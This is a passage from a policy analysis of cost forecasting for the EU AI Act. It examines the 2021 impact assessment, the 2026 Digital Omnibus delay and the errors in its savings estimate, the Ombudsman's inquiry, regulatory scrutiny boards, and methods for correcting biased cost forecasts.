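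The Center returned to the subject in December 2021 with *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), which argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a lot of ordinary software and create significant extra costs. Companies had made the same complaint in the 2020 consultation about the definition suggested by the Commission's expert group. At least 24 business papers called that definition too broad and five called it too narrow, while universities and NGOs mostly thought it too narrow.

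A broad definition of AI adds costs only where the software does something on the high-risk list. A spreadsheet that adds up invoices isn't subject to the main duties even if it counts as AI, but a simple scoring formula that ranks job applicants could be. The final law defines AI more narrowly than the proposal did, so somewhat fewer systems should count as high-risk.

The organisations that published these figures have predictable interests. The Center opposes the law and gave the highest figures, the Commission proposed it and gave the lowest, and CEPS, which worked for the Commission, came in between. But all three used the same hypothetical system costing €170,000, so a mistake in that figure or in the hours per task would affect all their estimates.

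### Duties that legislators added later

The Parliament and the Council negotiated over the proposal for about three years, and the final law includes versions of several ideas that the European Commission had rejected in 2021. For example, the Commission had decided against requiring a separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, but the law requires one from public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems. The 2021 figures don't include this added cost for users.

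Officials had also rejected letting each developer judge whether its own system was high-risk. But under the final law, a developer whose system is on the list can argue that the system poses no significant risk, as long as the developer documents the reasons. This should lower the share of systems treated as high-risk, possibly by a lot, depending on how many developers use the exception and how often authorities challenge them.

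The biggest addition covered general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The 2021 assessment estimated costs for AI applications, each with its own intended use, and its cost tables have no line for general-purpose models. Officials noted in 2021 that most AI systems in use still followed rules written by programmers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators then focused much of the negotiations on rules for the models behind such products.

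Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

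The 2021 method can't supply a compliance cost for a very large model. For a hypothetical model that cost €100 million to develop, compliance would cost €29,277 (0.03% of the development cost) using the study's fixed amount per system, but €17.2 million using its rate of 17.2% of development cost. The two results differ by a factor of almost 600. Both approaches give the same answer for a system that costs €170,000, and Renda and colleagues had no reason to ask which was right for a much larger one.

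Companies don't have to publish what they spend on these duties, and even a developer that disclosed its spending would have trouble working out how much was due to the EU law. California's SB 53, for example, also requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose that a developer spends €2 million a year on tests and reports that satisfy both laws. If officials in Brussels and California each treat the other's law as part of the baseline, neither forecast will include the €2 million. The developer may also have done half of this work voluntarily before either law applied.

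Some of the spending should save other companies money. Renda and colleagues had worried that a firm that buys an AI system and trains it further with its own data would have to show that the result complies, even though it might know little about the original training data. It was also unclear whether the buyer or the original developer would be responsible for documenting that data. If a model's developer now documents it once, hundreds of companies that build on the model won't each have to work it out. An estimate that counted only the developer's spending would overstate the cost of the new duties, and one that kept the 2021 cost per high-risk system unchanged would miss the saving.

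## The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties were due to apply to hiring software and other listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them six days before that date. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, began as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. An omnibus amends several laws at once, and since 2025 the Commission has mostly used omnibuses to reduce burdens on business.

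The Commission published no impact assessment with its proposal to change the AI Act. Its officials instead wrote a staff working document, which also covers changes to the EU's rules on privacy, data and cybersecurity. Replacing an impact assessment with a staff working document had become common. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 48 legislative proposals in 2025 that came from the Commission's published work programme. Of these, 23 had an impact assessment, 23 had a staff working document instead, and two had neither.

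### What the EU changed

| Duty | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission wanted the dates for the high-risk rules to depend on when harmonised standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write, and the law presumes that a firm following them complies. The Parliament preferred fixed dates. It adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and on 16 June it approved the text agreed with the Council.

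The new law also lightens several duties. From February 2025, firms had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to "take measures to support" that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level. All small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest. The definition of a safety component is narrower, so fewer AI systems inside products will count as high-risk. The main duties no longer cover AI in machinery, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

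Legislators also added two bans that weren't in the Commission's proposal, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Few people would want a cost-benefit calculation before banning an app made for either purpose, but the bans also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and its developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The working document contains no estimate of what those precautions cost.

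By August 2027 the Commission has to specify which duties for high-risk AI it can limit for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself. In 2025 it published 741 delegated and implementing acts, and the Council found that none had an impact assessment. Most were routine, but exempting a type of medical device from part of the AI Act would not be.

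### How officials calculated the savings

In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials estimated that the AI changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year | What the final law does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Delays them to fixed dates |
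| No duty on firms to ensure staff knowledge of AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Keeps a weaker duty |
| Less paperwork for firms just above the small-business limit | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Reduces the paperwork |
| No registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million | Keeps a simpler registration |
| More supervision by the Commission's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Extends its supervision, with exceptions |

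The biggest estimated saving came from the Commission's plan to abolish the duty on staff knowledge. Legislators had added this duty during the original negotiations, so the 2021 assessment didn't cover it. The Commission later estimated that it cost about as much as a mid-range forecast for all the high-risk duties together. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of the duty instead of abolishing it. Without the savings from this duty and from registration, the total saving falls to between €74 million and €210 million, plus whatever firms save because the new versions are easier to follow.

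The figure of €1,000 per firm was the officials' judgement. They had surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early, and 36% of those who answered the question chose a range of €0 to €10,000 a year. Officials settled on an average of "up to" €1,000 because large companies were over-represented and many firms would train their staff anyway. They then multiplied €1,000 by the number of firms with at least ten employees that use AI, treating the upper limit as the average.

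The saving from the delay came from the same survey. Officials asked how much more it would cost to comply with the high-risk duties if no standards were available. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50 to 80%, and 27% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Officials didn't explain how they got from these answers to 34%, but the number matches a calculation that puts the first group at 80%, the next two at the middle of their ranges and the rest at zero:

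0.2 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.4 × 0 = 34%

Excluding the people who gave no figure would raise the average to 57%, so including them made the estimated saving smaller. But the survey had just 44 responses, and the published percentages fit only if 15 or 30 firms answered this question, so the whole estimate comes from the nine or 18 firms that gave a figure.

Officials then applied the 34% to their 2021 cost forecast, though firms may not have had that forecast in mind. At a meeting that September, a business association put the cost of complying at €100,000 for each high-risk project, about 15 times the €6,000–7,000 per system in the 2021 assessment. A third of €100,000 is a much more serious problem for a small developer than a third of €7,000. The forecast had also probably subtracted the cost of existing practice twice, and officials did not correct this.

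The clearest error is that officials treated the saving from the delay as a yearly one when they estimated that the whole digital package would save businesses about €5 billion by the end of 2029. That total is exactly the one-off savings plus three years of the yearly savings, using the top of every range, so the delay contributes 3 × €204 million = €612 million. But the delay lasts 16 months at most, and the saving comes from firms not having to work without standards, so it ends once the standards exist. Sixteen months at €204 million a year is €272 million.

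The estimate of the paperwork saving contains a smaller error. Officials started with 38,000 firms just above the small-business limit, of which 41% use AI. They assumed that a third of those firms develop AI and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. These figures give about 520 firms and a saving of about €1 million. The officials' count of 1,250 firms seems to come from leaving out the 41%.

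Officials wrote in one place that the package would save "at least" €5 billion and in an annex that it would save "up to" that amount. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), its public announcement, correctly uses "up to". The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings.

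Officials and firms both had an interest in a high estimate of savings, but these figures only partly reflect it. Officials rejected the highest industry numbers, counted missing answers as zero and included no saving for simplifying quality management systems, whose cost they had also left out in 2021. The savings are exaggerated mostly because of how officials added up the numbers.

### Whom the Commission consulted

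The Commission ran an open call for evidence on the whole digital package from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and received 512 responses. Companies and business associations sent 63% of them, NGOs 9%, trade unions 2% and consumer organisations less than 2%. About 400 responses had a paper attached. The Commission published its proposal five weeks after the call closed. A separate consultation on AI policy in spring 2025 drew 230 responses, 131 of them from companies and business associations.

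The "reality check" on the AI Act was a two-and-a-half-hour online meeting on 16 September. Officials advertised it through business support networks and the AI Pact, then chose ten company representatives from the applicants. A business association also took part, and officials invited two civil society organisations, so the meeting wasn't limited to companies, as critics complain such meetings usually are. The published record lists nine cost and staffing figures, all from business, and no estimate of harm. Officials had asked participants about the cost of preparing to comply, but hadn't asked them to estimate harm.

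They also held individual meetings about the digital package with 45 organisations. Five were consumer or digital rights groups, and most of the others were companies (such as Google, IBM and Uber) or business associations.

Most businesses that commented on the high-risk duties wanted a delay. Some asked for a year without penalties while firms complied voluntarily, others for a postponement of six to 24 months after the standards came out, and others for different dates in different sectors. Smaller firms had somewhat different priorities. In a panel of 106 small and medium-sized firms, the most common difficulty with the Act was working out which rules applied (30%), ahead of access to standards and guidance (18%). Asked what would help most, 33% chose templates and toolkits, and 27% a contact point for free advice. These answers suggest that a delay alone wouldn't solve the firms' main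 problem, though they don't show that the firms opposed one, because the question offered forms of support.

Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed postponement, as did some standards bodies and citizens. They argued that it would discourage companies that were about to invest in compliance. A developer that had already paid to test and document its hiring software by mid-2026 would compete until December 2027 with developers that hadn't. The savings estimate doesn't include this disadvantage.

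### What the delay might cost

Officials described the delay's effect on people but didn't quantify it. They wrote that it could "slightly delay" some of the Act's social benefits and could postpone the protection of fundamental rights. They called this proportionate because the alternative was to apply rules that might be impracticable or extremely expensive. They expected no change in safety because the amendments didn't alter the requirements or the systems covered. This reasoning doesn't account for the delay, during which the postponed requirements don't protect anyone.

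For some systems, the change is also more than a delay. Under the Act, a type of high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. A developer that launches a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, whereas under the old date the program would have had to comply from its first day. A later start date means more systems fall under this exception. Developers update software often, so the effect depends on how large a change authorities treat as significant. The working document doesn't mention any of this.

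Officials could have done a break-even calculation. The delay's claimed saving of €68 million to €204 million a year equals the harm from about 23,000 to 68,000 unfair rejections, at the hiring example's invented figure of €3,000 each. The 2021 study implied about 39,000 new high-risk systems for 2025. If the duties would have prevented two unfair rejections a year, or comparable harm, for each of those systems, the delay would cost more than it saved. Hiring programs are only some of these systems, and a few of the others could do much more damage.

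The delay may also have given up little protection in 2026, because many national authorities weren't ready to enforce the duties, and developers without standards might have produced documents that nobody could judge. This is a reasonable argument and the strongest one for the Commission's conclusion, but to support it, officials would have needed to estimate how much firms would have done by August 2026 under the old law. They could have asked firms this in the AI Pact survey.

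### The Ombudsman's inquiry

While the AI changes were going through the legislature, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was examining how the Commission had prepared other laws without impact assessments. Her inquiry covered proposals on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm subsidies, but not the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Ombudsman announced her main finding on 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI changes. The Commission's rules let it skip an impact assessment in urgent cases but didn't define urgency. It had based its claims of urgency on its leadership's political priorities in the sustainability case, geopolitical trends in the migration case and farmers' protests in the third. The Ombudsman concluded that, on that reading, anything could be urgent if the Commission's leaders decided it was.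 She also found that the Commission had kept poor records of who approved the exemptions, published the supporting analysis late and, in two of the cases, failed to consult a broad and balanced range of people. In the sustainability case, it had given its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft. She found that together these failings amounted to maladministration.

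The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons to act urgently in all three cases. But it agreed to consider "more transparent parameters" for urgency, to record and explain exemptions, and to publish supporting analysis within three months of a proposal.

Its April 2026 paper on law-making lists four such parameters: actual or expected crises, the consequences of not acting immediately, legal deadlines, and a "political context" that calls for urgent action. The paper makes an early call for evidence the main form of consultation on urgent proposals. It also drops the February reply's commitment to always include a summary of what stakeholders said in the analysis.

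The organisations that had complained wanted to limit urgency to cases such as natural disasters and health emergencies, and to rule out simplification as a reason. They also objected that the same commissioner both grants exemptions and is responsible for simplification, and that nobody else decides on exemptions for that commissioner's own proposals.

The Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026, a week after the Parliament approved the AI changes. She welcomed the Commission's cooperation but found "political context" too vague and remained concerned that urgent law-making could become the norm. She also doubted that a call for evidence was enough, because people respond to it before the Commission has worked out its options. Her decision leaves the matter open until the Commission finishes revising its rules and applies them.

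The AI proposal looks better than those three cases in some respects. The Commission published its analysis on the same day as the proposal, with a long summary of the consultations that included the objections to delay. It also faced a legal deadline. But people who answered the call for evidence in September 2025 had no draft to comment on, the weakness the Ombudsman described.

### Whether the deadline justified skipping the assessment

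Standards bodies hadn't finished the standards and several countries hadn't appointed authorities, so the Commission's case for the delay doesn't depend much on its savings estimate. Anyone could check both facts without trusting a company's figures. Firms can legally comply without the standards, but some would then need an outside body to certify their systems, and few such bodies were ready.

However, the deadline had been in the law since 2024, and companies had named missing standards as their main obstacle in the consultation that ended in June 2025. Several of the other changes also had nothing to do with the deadline. The duty on staff knowledge had applied since February 2025, and the change to the registration of exempted systems could have waited for a proper assessment. The Commission could have proposed the new dates in a separate short law and assessed the other changes. *A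 Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a committee of the European Parliament, likewise separates administrative simplification in the package from changes to people's protection.

Some companies thought the relief was too small. Rail companies had asked for a general exemption for existing systems, and several large businesses, mostly from outside Europe, wanted to change the threshold above which general-purpose models face the strictest duties. The Commission proposed neither. The 16-month delay is also shorter than the 24 months some had requested. These requests don't show how much relief was right, because the firms making them would benefit from any further delay, and officials had no estimate of how much each extra month would harm the public.

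Even a flawed impact assessment would probably have been more reliable than this consultation on the most important questions, because it would have had to compare options. Some businesses asked for a year without penalties. This might have given firms most of the relief of a delay while still applying the duties to systems launched in 2027. Free advice and templates might have helped small developers more than either a grace period or a delay. Officials recorded these suggestions but didn't estimate the effects of the grace period or compare it with the delay they chose.

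An assessment also has to set out its assumptions, so outsiders can correct them, as they did with the 2021 figures. The working document shows its arithmetic, so its triple-counted saving is easy to find. A consultation summary gives readers less to check. If 77.5% of companies developing AI say that the timetable is their main problem, that answer doesn't show how much a delay would help them.

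A published error can stay in use for years. The Commission still based its 2025 savings figure on its 2021 estimate, although by then the law had changed and companies were reporting much higher costs. A bad number in an official assessment can mislead people more than no number, particularly when they forget the conditions attached to it. An assessment that put the risk of delay at zero because nobody had measured it would have been worse than one that said the risk was unknown.

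The Commission also had more time than it seemed to. Parliament and the Council took eight months to adopt the changes. The Commission could have published a fuller analysis in February 2026, a month before the Parliament settled its position on the dates. That would still have been within the three months the Commission allows itself in urgent cases.

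## Quality reviews and ways to correct the estimates

A full impact assessment of the 2026 changes to the AI Act would normally have gone to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The Board might still have missed that officials counted the one-off saving from the delay three times. In 2021 the Board got officials to explain their cost per AI system, but the published figure probably still subtracted the cost of existing practice twice. Reviewers in Brussels, London and Stockholm check whether an assessment is complete, clear and well argued, but seldom check later whether its forecasts came true.

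### What reviewers grade

In *Impact assessments in the EU institutions* (2010), the European Court of Auditors examined how the EU's impact assessment system had worked from 2003 to 2008. The auditors analysed a sample of the Commission's assessments, compared the EU's system with others, and surveyed and interviewed people who wrote, reviewed or used the reports. They judged the system against agreements between the EU institutions, the Commission's guidelines and OECD good practice. They concluded that the assessments had helped the institutions make decisions, and that readers in the Parliament and the Council found them useful. They also found that a lack of data made it hard to quantify effects, and that officials hadn't always analysed enforcement costs and paperwork properly.

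These are sensible criteria for a decision-making procedure, but a legislator can find a cost table useful even when its figures are wrong.

In 2020 the European Court of Auditors reviewed the subject again, relying mainly on published material. It cited the Board's finding that only a quarter of assessments fully quantified both costs and benefits. (Bruegel's figure of 40% is for costs alone.) In 2018, two of the ten quality elements the Board scored were still below its acceptable level after departments had revised their drafts. Fewer than a third of assessments made proper use of a sound evaluation of the existing law. This matters for forecasts because officials would normally use an evaluation to look up what firms spent on an earlier rule.

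The charts in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show the types of opinion the Board gave, the average quality of drafts, and how many drafts quantified costs and benefits, but not how accurate past forecasts were.

Britain has a similar system. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) covers 174 assessments since 2020. The Committee rates four areas of each assessment, and the table shows the percentage it rated good or satisfactory.

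| Area | Before April 2022 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and options | 84% | 71% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 90% | 76% |
| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Plans for monitoring and evaluation | 63% | 71% |

Of 122 assessments under the framework that Britain introduced in 2023, 95% got a green rating after scrutiny and six got a red one, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). Departments can revise an assessment that the Committee rejects. The share rejected on first submission rose from 18% to 40% over the first two years, then fell to 29%.

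A green rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) means that the committee has no significant concerns about the quality of the submission, according to *RPC opinions and ratings explained*. The committee comments on how well a department has supported its case, not on whether the policy is a good one.

Cost-benefit analysis scored highest in both periods, although it relies more than the other areas on figures from firms, which reviewers have to take largely on trust.

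Sweden's results are worse. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) covers 252 opinions, the most since the council began its work. The council found only 41% of the assessments acceptable, compared with about 60% in recent years. It wants to see drafts earlier and to be able to ask for poor ones to be resubmitted for a second review.

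A lower score can mean that assessments got worse, that reviewers got stricter, or that the proposals were harder to assess. It does not show how accurate the forecasts were. Reviewers could find out whether better-rated forecasts are more accurate by comparing their ratings with later outcomes. Britain is well placed to try this. The Committee's ratings go back to 2020, and British law requires departments to review many rules within five years, so the earliest reviews are now due. Suppose that actual costs differed from the forecast by 30% on average where the Committee had rated the cost-benefit analysis good, and by 80% where it had rated it weak. Ministers could then use the rating to decide how far to trust a cost forecast. If the average error were 50% in both groups, the rating would not help them judge accuracy.

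Reviewers also have nothing to check when the Commission makes a proposal without an impact assessment. The Council of the European Union calculates that an average of 48% of Commission proposals have come with an assessment since 2014, but only 15% did in 2024. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed 50 assessments in 2023, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*, and three in 2024, when a new Commission was taking over. The Swedish Better Regulation Council (2026) complains that assessments were missing from the omnibus packages. The Commission presented ten of these packages in 2025.

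Many proposals don't need an assessment, but the Commission hasn't always explained why it left one out. The European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission gave no public reason for omitting an assessment for 7% of the proposals in its work programmes from 2015 to 2018. One detailed analysis found the explanations doubtful in two-thirds of the cases it covered.

### The Board's independence

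The Board is part of the Commission, whose work it reviews. When the Commission asked for views on its law-making system, respondents split evenly on whether the Board was impartial, according to the European Court of Auditors. Some critics pointed out that most of its members were Commission officials. Others wanted the Board to check the Commission's reasons for skipping an assessment, and whether the final proposal matched the options that officials had assessed.

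The April 2026 reform didn't give the Board the power to check claims of urgency. Alberto Alemanno, in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), calls this a fundamental gap, because the decision to treat a proposal as urgent largely determines how much scrutiny it gets. He adds that the Commission decides which proposals count as "targeted", so it can avoid a graded opinion by describing a big change as a small one. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, also complains that the reform doesn't make the Board more independent. Alemanno founded the group, so the two criticisms aren't independent of each other.

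The European Commission replies that the Board will now see a wider range of proposals, including some that nobody used to review. Recommendations are better than no review for those proposals, but they are probably worse than a grade for proposals that would otherwise have received one. The European Court of Auditors found that drafts rated "positive with reservations" were less likely to improve than drafts with a negative opinion, which departments had to resubmit. The duty to resubmit may not fully explain this difference, because weaker drafts also have more room for improvement. But if it is an important part of the explanation, recommendations alone will improve assessments less than grades did.

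The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion *Omnibus to simplify energy product legislation* (2026) recommended that officials describe their assumptions systematically, and criticised them for not explaining the costs and benefits of two measures well enough to compare them. The Board received the draft on 29 April and signed its opinion on 22 May. Reviewers can notice an unexplained assumption in three weeks, but they can't run a survey to replace it.

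More independence wouldn't solve this problem. Britain's Committee is outside the departments it reviews, but it also judges the quality of their analysis from the documents they send.

### The competitiveness check

Since 2023, the Commission's assessments have also had to include a competitiveness check, which the Board reviews. Officials describe how a proposal would affect firms' costs, prices, ability to innovate and position against foreign competitors, and how it would affect small firms in particular. National governments want this to continue, and in December 2025 they invited the Commission to include a "competitiveness test" where relevant, according to the Council of the European Union.

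The check addresses an omission in the 2021 assessment of the AI Act, which left the indirect costs of the Act's main requirements blank. But firms supply much of the evidence on lost sales and abandoned products, and outsiders find that evidence harder to verify than figures for hours of work.

Officials can at least compare the cost with the developer's revenue. In the hiring example, the rule adds €18,000 a year per system (60% of €30,000). A developer with 100 customers who each pay €10,000 a year could cover the whole cost by raising prices 1.8%, but one with five such customers would have to raise them 36%. If the rule applies to every program sold in the EU, foreign developers face the same cost there, so European developers are at a disadvantage only when they sell abroad. Anyone claiming that the rule would destroy the industry would therefore need evidence about small developers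 or exporters.

### Ranges and the sources behind them

Officials who publish a single figure for the cost of a rule make it look more certain than it is. Suppose that, for the hiring rule, officials are unsure about all three factors in the cost formula:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per system per year | €20,000 | €45,000 |
| Number of systems | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Share of the work still to be done | 50% | 80% |

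Multiplying the three low figures gives €15 million a year, and multiplying the three high ones gives €90 million. This range is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because the three figures are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, a standard calculation gives a 90% chance that the total is between about €22 million and €63 million.

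That calculation assumes that the three figures come from independent sources. If one trade association supplied them all and tends to round up, it probably rounded up all three, and the range of €15 million to €90 million better reflects the uncertainty. Officials therefore need to know who supplied each part of a total to work out how uncertain it is.

A range can also be too narrow. Ontario's 20% margin for waste water monitoring held for the total but not for metal mines or power companies. The Commission produced its range for the AI Act almost entirely by varying the share of systems assumed to be high-risk. If officials had subtracted existing practice from the cost per system only once, the top of the range would have been above €600 million instead of €500 million.

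California's estimates of how many businesses its 2018 privacy law covered spanned a 36-fold range. This honestly reflected the uncertainty but gave officials little help. A range that wide is mainly useful for showing which number to investigate next.

To make the sources visible, officials could publish a short table with every forecast. For the hiring rule, it might look like this (the entries are invented):

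| Figure | Who supplied it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 per system | A trade association's survey of 22 developers | Price quotes from testing companies |
| 2,000 systems | The same association's count of its members' products | A survey of employers |
| 40% of the work already done | Developers' own answers | Test records from a sample of systems |

With labels, readers would see at once that all three figures come from the industry, even if a consultancy compiled them. Labels would also have made it harder to attribute the €400,000 figure for the AI Act to the Commission.

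The governments' December 2025 conclusions go partway toward this by calling on the Commission to share the data, assumptions and methods behind its assessments with the Parliament and the Council, according to the Council of the European Union. Sharing them would help because legislators change the proposals. If a legislator wants to extend the hiring rule to software that ranks employees for promotion, somebody could add those systems to the original calculation. Neither the Parliament nor the Council currently does this. The European Commission wants them to estimate the costs of substantial amendments with a simple method that all three institutions share.

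Some firms won't hand over cost data if their competitors can read it. Officials could publish the type of source and the number of firms without naming any firm, as statistical offices do. This would be harder for informal meetings. Kergueno and colleagues point out that the April 2026 reform sets no transparency or registration requirements for targeted consultations such as reality checks, so a number officials first heard in such a meeting may have no traceable source.

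### Measuring costs independently

Officials can also pay someone outside the industry to estimate the cost. For California's rule on low-emission cars, the state's own estimate was much closer to the actual cost than the industry's, although the state also made that comparison.

Independent engineers have no motive to exaggerate, but they can make the same honest mistakes as firms, and may know less than the firms do about cheaper ways to comply. The EPA made such a mistake when it relied on engineering models that assumed firms would buy certain equipment.

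The cost of testing AI systems is easier to measure than most compliance costs, because officials can commission the tests themselves. Suppose they pay a laboratory to test and document ten hiring programs and record the hours. At €30,000 each, this would cost €300,000, less than 1% of the rule's forecast cost for one year. If costs typically vary between programs by about half the average, ten measurements would give the average to within about 36% either way, at 95% confidence. That is rough, but enough to reject an industry estimate of twice the true cost.

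The trial would have errors of its own. Developers who volunteer are probably better prepared than most, which would make the cost look low. The laboratory would be doing the work for the first time, which would make the cost look high. Officials should also check who else the laboratory works for, since the consultancy that the Commission hired to study the cost of REACH was also working for the chemical industry. A testing company, by contrast, has a reason to quote a low price, because it would sell more tests if the rule passed.

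### Choosing whom to ask

A survey can give the wrong answer even if everyone who replies is truthful. Suppose that 2,000 developers make hiring software, one system each. The rule would cost 200 of them €90,000 each, because they have never tested anything, and the other 1,800 only €10,000. The true average is €18,000. Now suppose that 30% of the developers with high costs answer the survey, because they are worried, but only 5% of the others do. The officials get 60 answers of €90,000 and 90 answers of €10,000, which average

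(60 × 90,000 + 90 × 10,000) ÷ 150 = €42,000

This is more than twice the true figure, although nobody has exaggerated.

In 2024 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that the quality of the Commission's evaluations had fallen to an all-time low, according to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025). Many evaluations relied too much on opinions, often from small, self-selected groups of stakeholders. The Board devoted a special chapter of its 2025 report to the evidence base of impact assessments, including the limits of opinion data. The AI Pact survey used to forecast savings from delaying the AI Act had the same flaw.

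The standard remedy is to draw a random sample from a business register and keep contacting the firms that don't answer. If officials know roughly how many developers already test their products, they can also weight the answers. In the example, they would count each of the 60 worried developers as 3.3 firms and each of the other 90 as 20, which brings the average back to €18,000. But they have to know which group each firm belongs to, and no register records that for a new technology.

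Hearing from a balance of businesses and NGOs helps the debate about whether to have a rule. The European Commission counted 288 responses when it asked for views on its own law-making in 2026. Companies and business associations sent 42% of them, NGOs sent 23%, and consumer organisations sent four responses. For cost figures, officials need a different balance, one that includes employers that have bought the software, laboratories that test it, and developers that already comply with a similar law elsewhere. All of them can give a second opinion on the hours that compliance takes, and most don't gain from a high estimate.

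### Adjusting a forecast by its track record

If past forecasts were usually too high, officials could scale down a new one by the same proportion. The first example in this reference was a duty to test AI systems that prevents €50 million of harm a year, with an industry estimate of €60 million for its cost. Let *k* be the ratio of forecast to realised cost. Then

realised cost = €60 million ÷ k

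and the rule is worth adopting if *k* is more than 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2. So officials don't need to know the exact cost. They only need to judge whether the industry's figure is at least a fifth too high.

The EPA's forecasts for the five rules that Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett studied give one possible range for *k*, from 0.74 (26% too low) to 2.56 (156% too high). Applied to the €60 million, this gives

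60 ÷ 2.56 = €23 million to 60 ÷ 0.74 = €81 million

Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger than the EPA's, so the lower figure could be even lower. The range includes €50 million, so this correction alone isn't enough to decide the matter.

In the 1999 study by Harrington and colleagues, officials had overestimated total cost for 63% of the rules with a clear result, generally by enough to put *k* above 1.2. Without the rules that used economic incentives or that firms didn't follow as expected, the figure is four out of nine, or 44%. A duty to test is more like these nine rules, so the record of environmental and workplace rules gives no strong reason to think that the industry's estimate is too high by a fifth. The forecasts in that sample came from officials, and industry's own forecasts have probably been worse.

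Officials should correct a cost forecast by averaging past realised costs as a share of their forecasts, then multiplying the new forecast by that average. Averaging the inverse ratio and dividing by it can change the decision. Suppose half of all past forecasts were double the realised cost and the other half were half the realised cost. The real cost behind a €60 million forecast is then equally likely to be €30 million or €120 million, which averages €75 million, so the rule isn't worthwhile. The correct method gives the same €75 million, because the realised shares of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25. The ratios of forecast to realised cost also average 1.25, but dividing by that gives €48 million, which makes the rule seem worthwhile.

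Ratios from environmental rules may not fit AI for other reasons. Complying with AI rules mostly takes people's time, so firms have less room to cut costs by switching to a cheaper machine or chemical. The GDPR can't supply a better ratio, because officials forecast a saving and firms' costs rose. The largest uncertainties in the AI Act's forecast were how many systems would be high-risk and how much of the required work developers already did, and a ratio based on smokestack equipment can't correct either.

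Officials could keep a separate record for each association, instead of one for all industry forecasts, to avoid punishing honest associations. An association would have a reason to be accurate if it knew that officials would compare its forecast with the result and cut its next forecast accordingly. This would work only for associations that deal with officials often, and only if somebody measured the results.

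### The British uplift for public projects

Britain has corrected cost and time forecasts for public projects in this way for more than 20 years. Planners tend to underestimate costs and delays, which the Treasury calls optimism bias. In 2002 the consultancy Mott MacDonald compared the forecasts for 50 large British public projects with what happened, and the Treasury turned the results into percentages for planners to add to their estimates. For standard buildings, the addition to capital costs is 2 to 24%. For unusual civil engineering, such as a difficult tunnel, it is 6 to 66%, and for equipment and development projects, which include many IT systems, it is 10 to 200%.

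Planners first add the highest percentage in the range to their cost estimate, then reduce that percentage as they show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. For a tunnel that they expect to cost £100 million, they start with £166 million, an addition of 66%. If they show that they have removed half of the risk, the addition falls to 33% and the estimate to £133 million.

This correction has two advantages over arguing about a particular project. It is based on what happened to similar projects, so a confident planner can't dismiss it without evidence. It is also public, so everyone knows the figure in advance. But this means a planner can lower the original estimate to offset the addition, just as a firm can raise its estimate if it expects officials to cut it.

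A similar table for the cost of rules would mostly have to lower the forecasts. It would also be harder to produce, because a government receives the final bill for a tunnel, while the cost of a rule is spread over thousands of firms that don't record it separately. A track record helps little when the projects in a category have little in common, as the range of 10 to 200% for equipment and development shows. AI rules might start with a range at least that wide. The Treasury's procedure would still be a good model, because anyone who wants to depart from the record has to justify doing so.

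### Measuring costs after a rule applies

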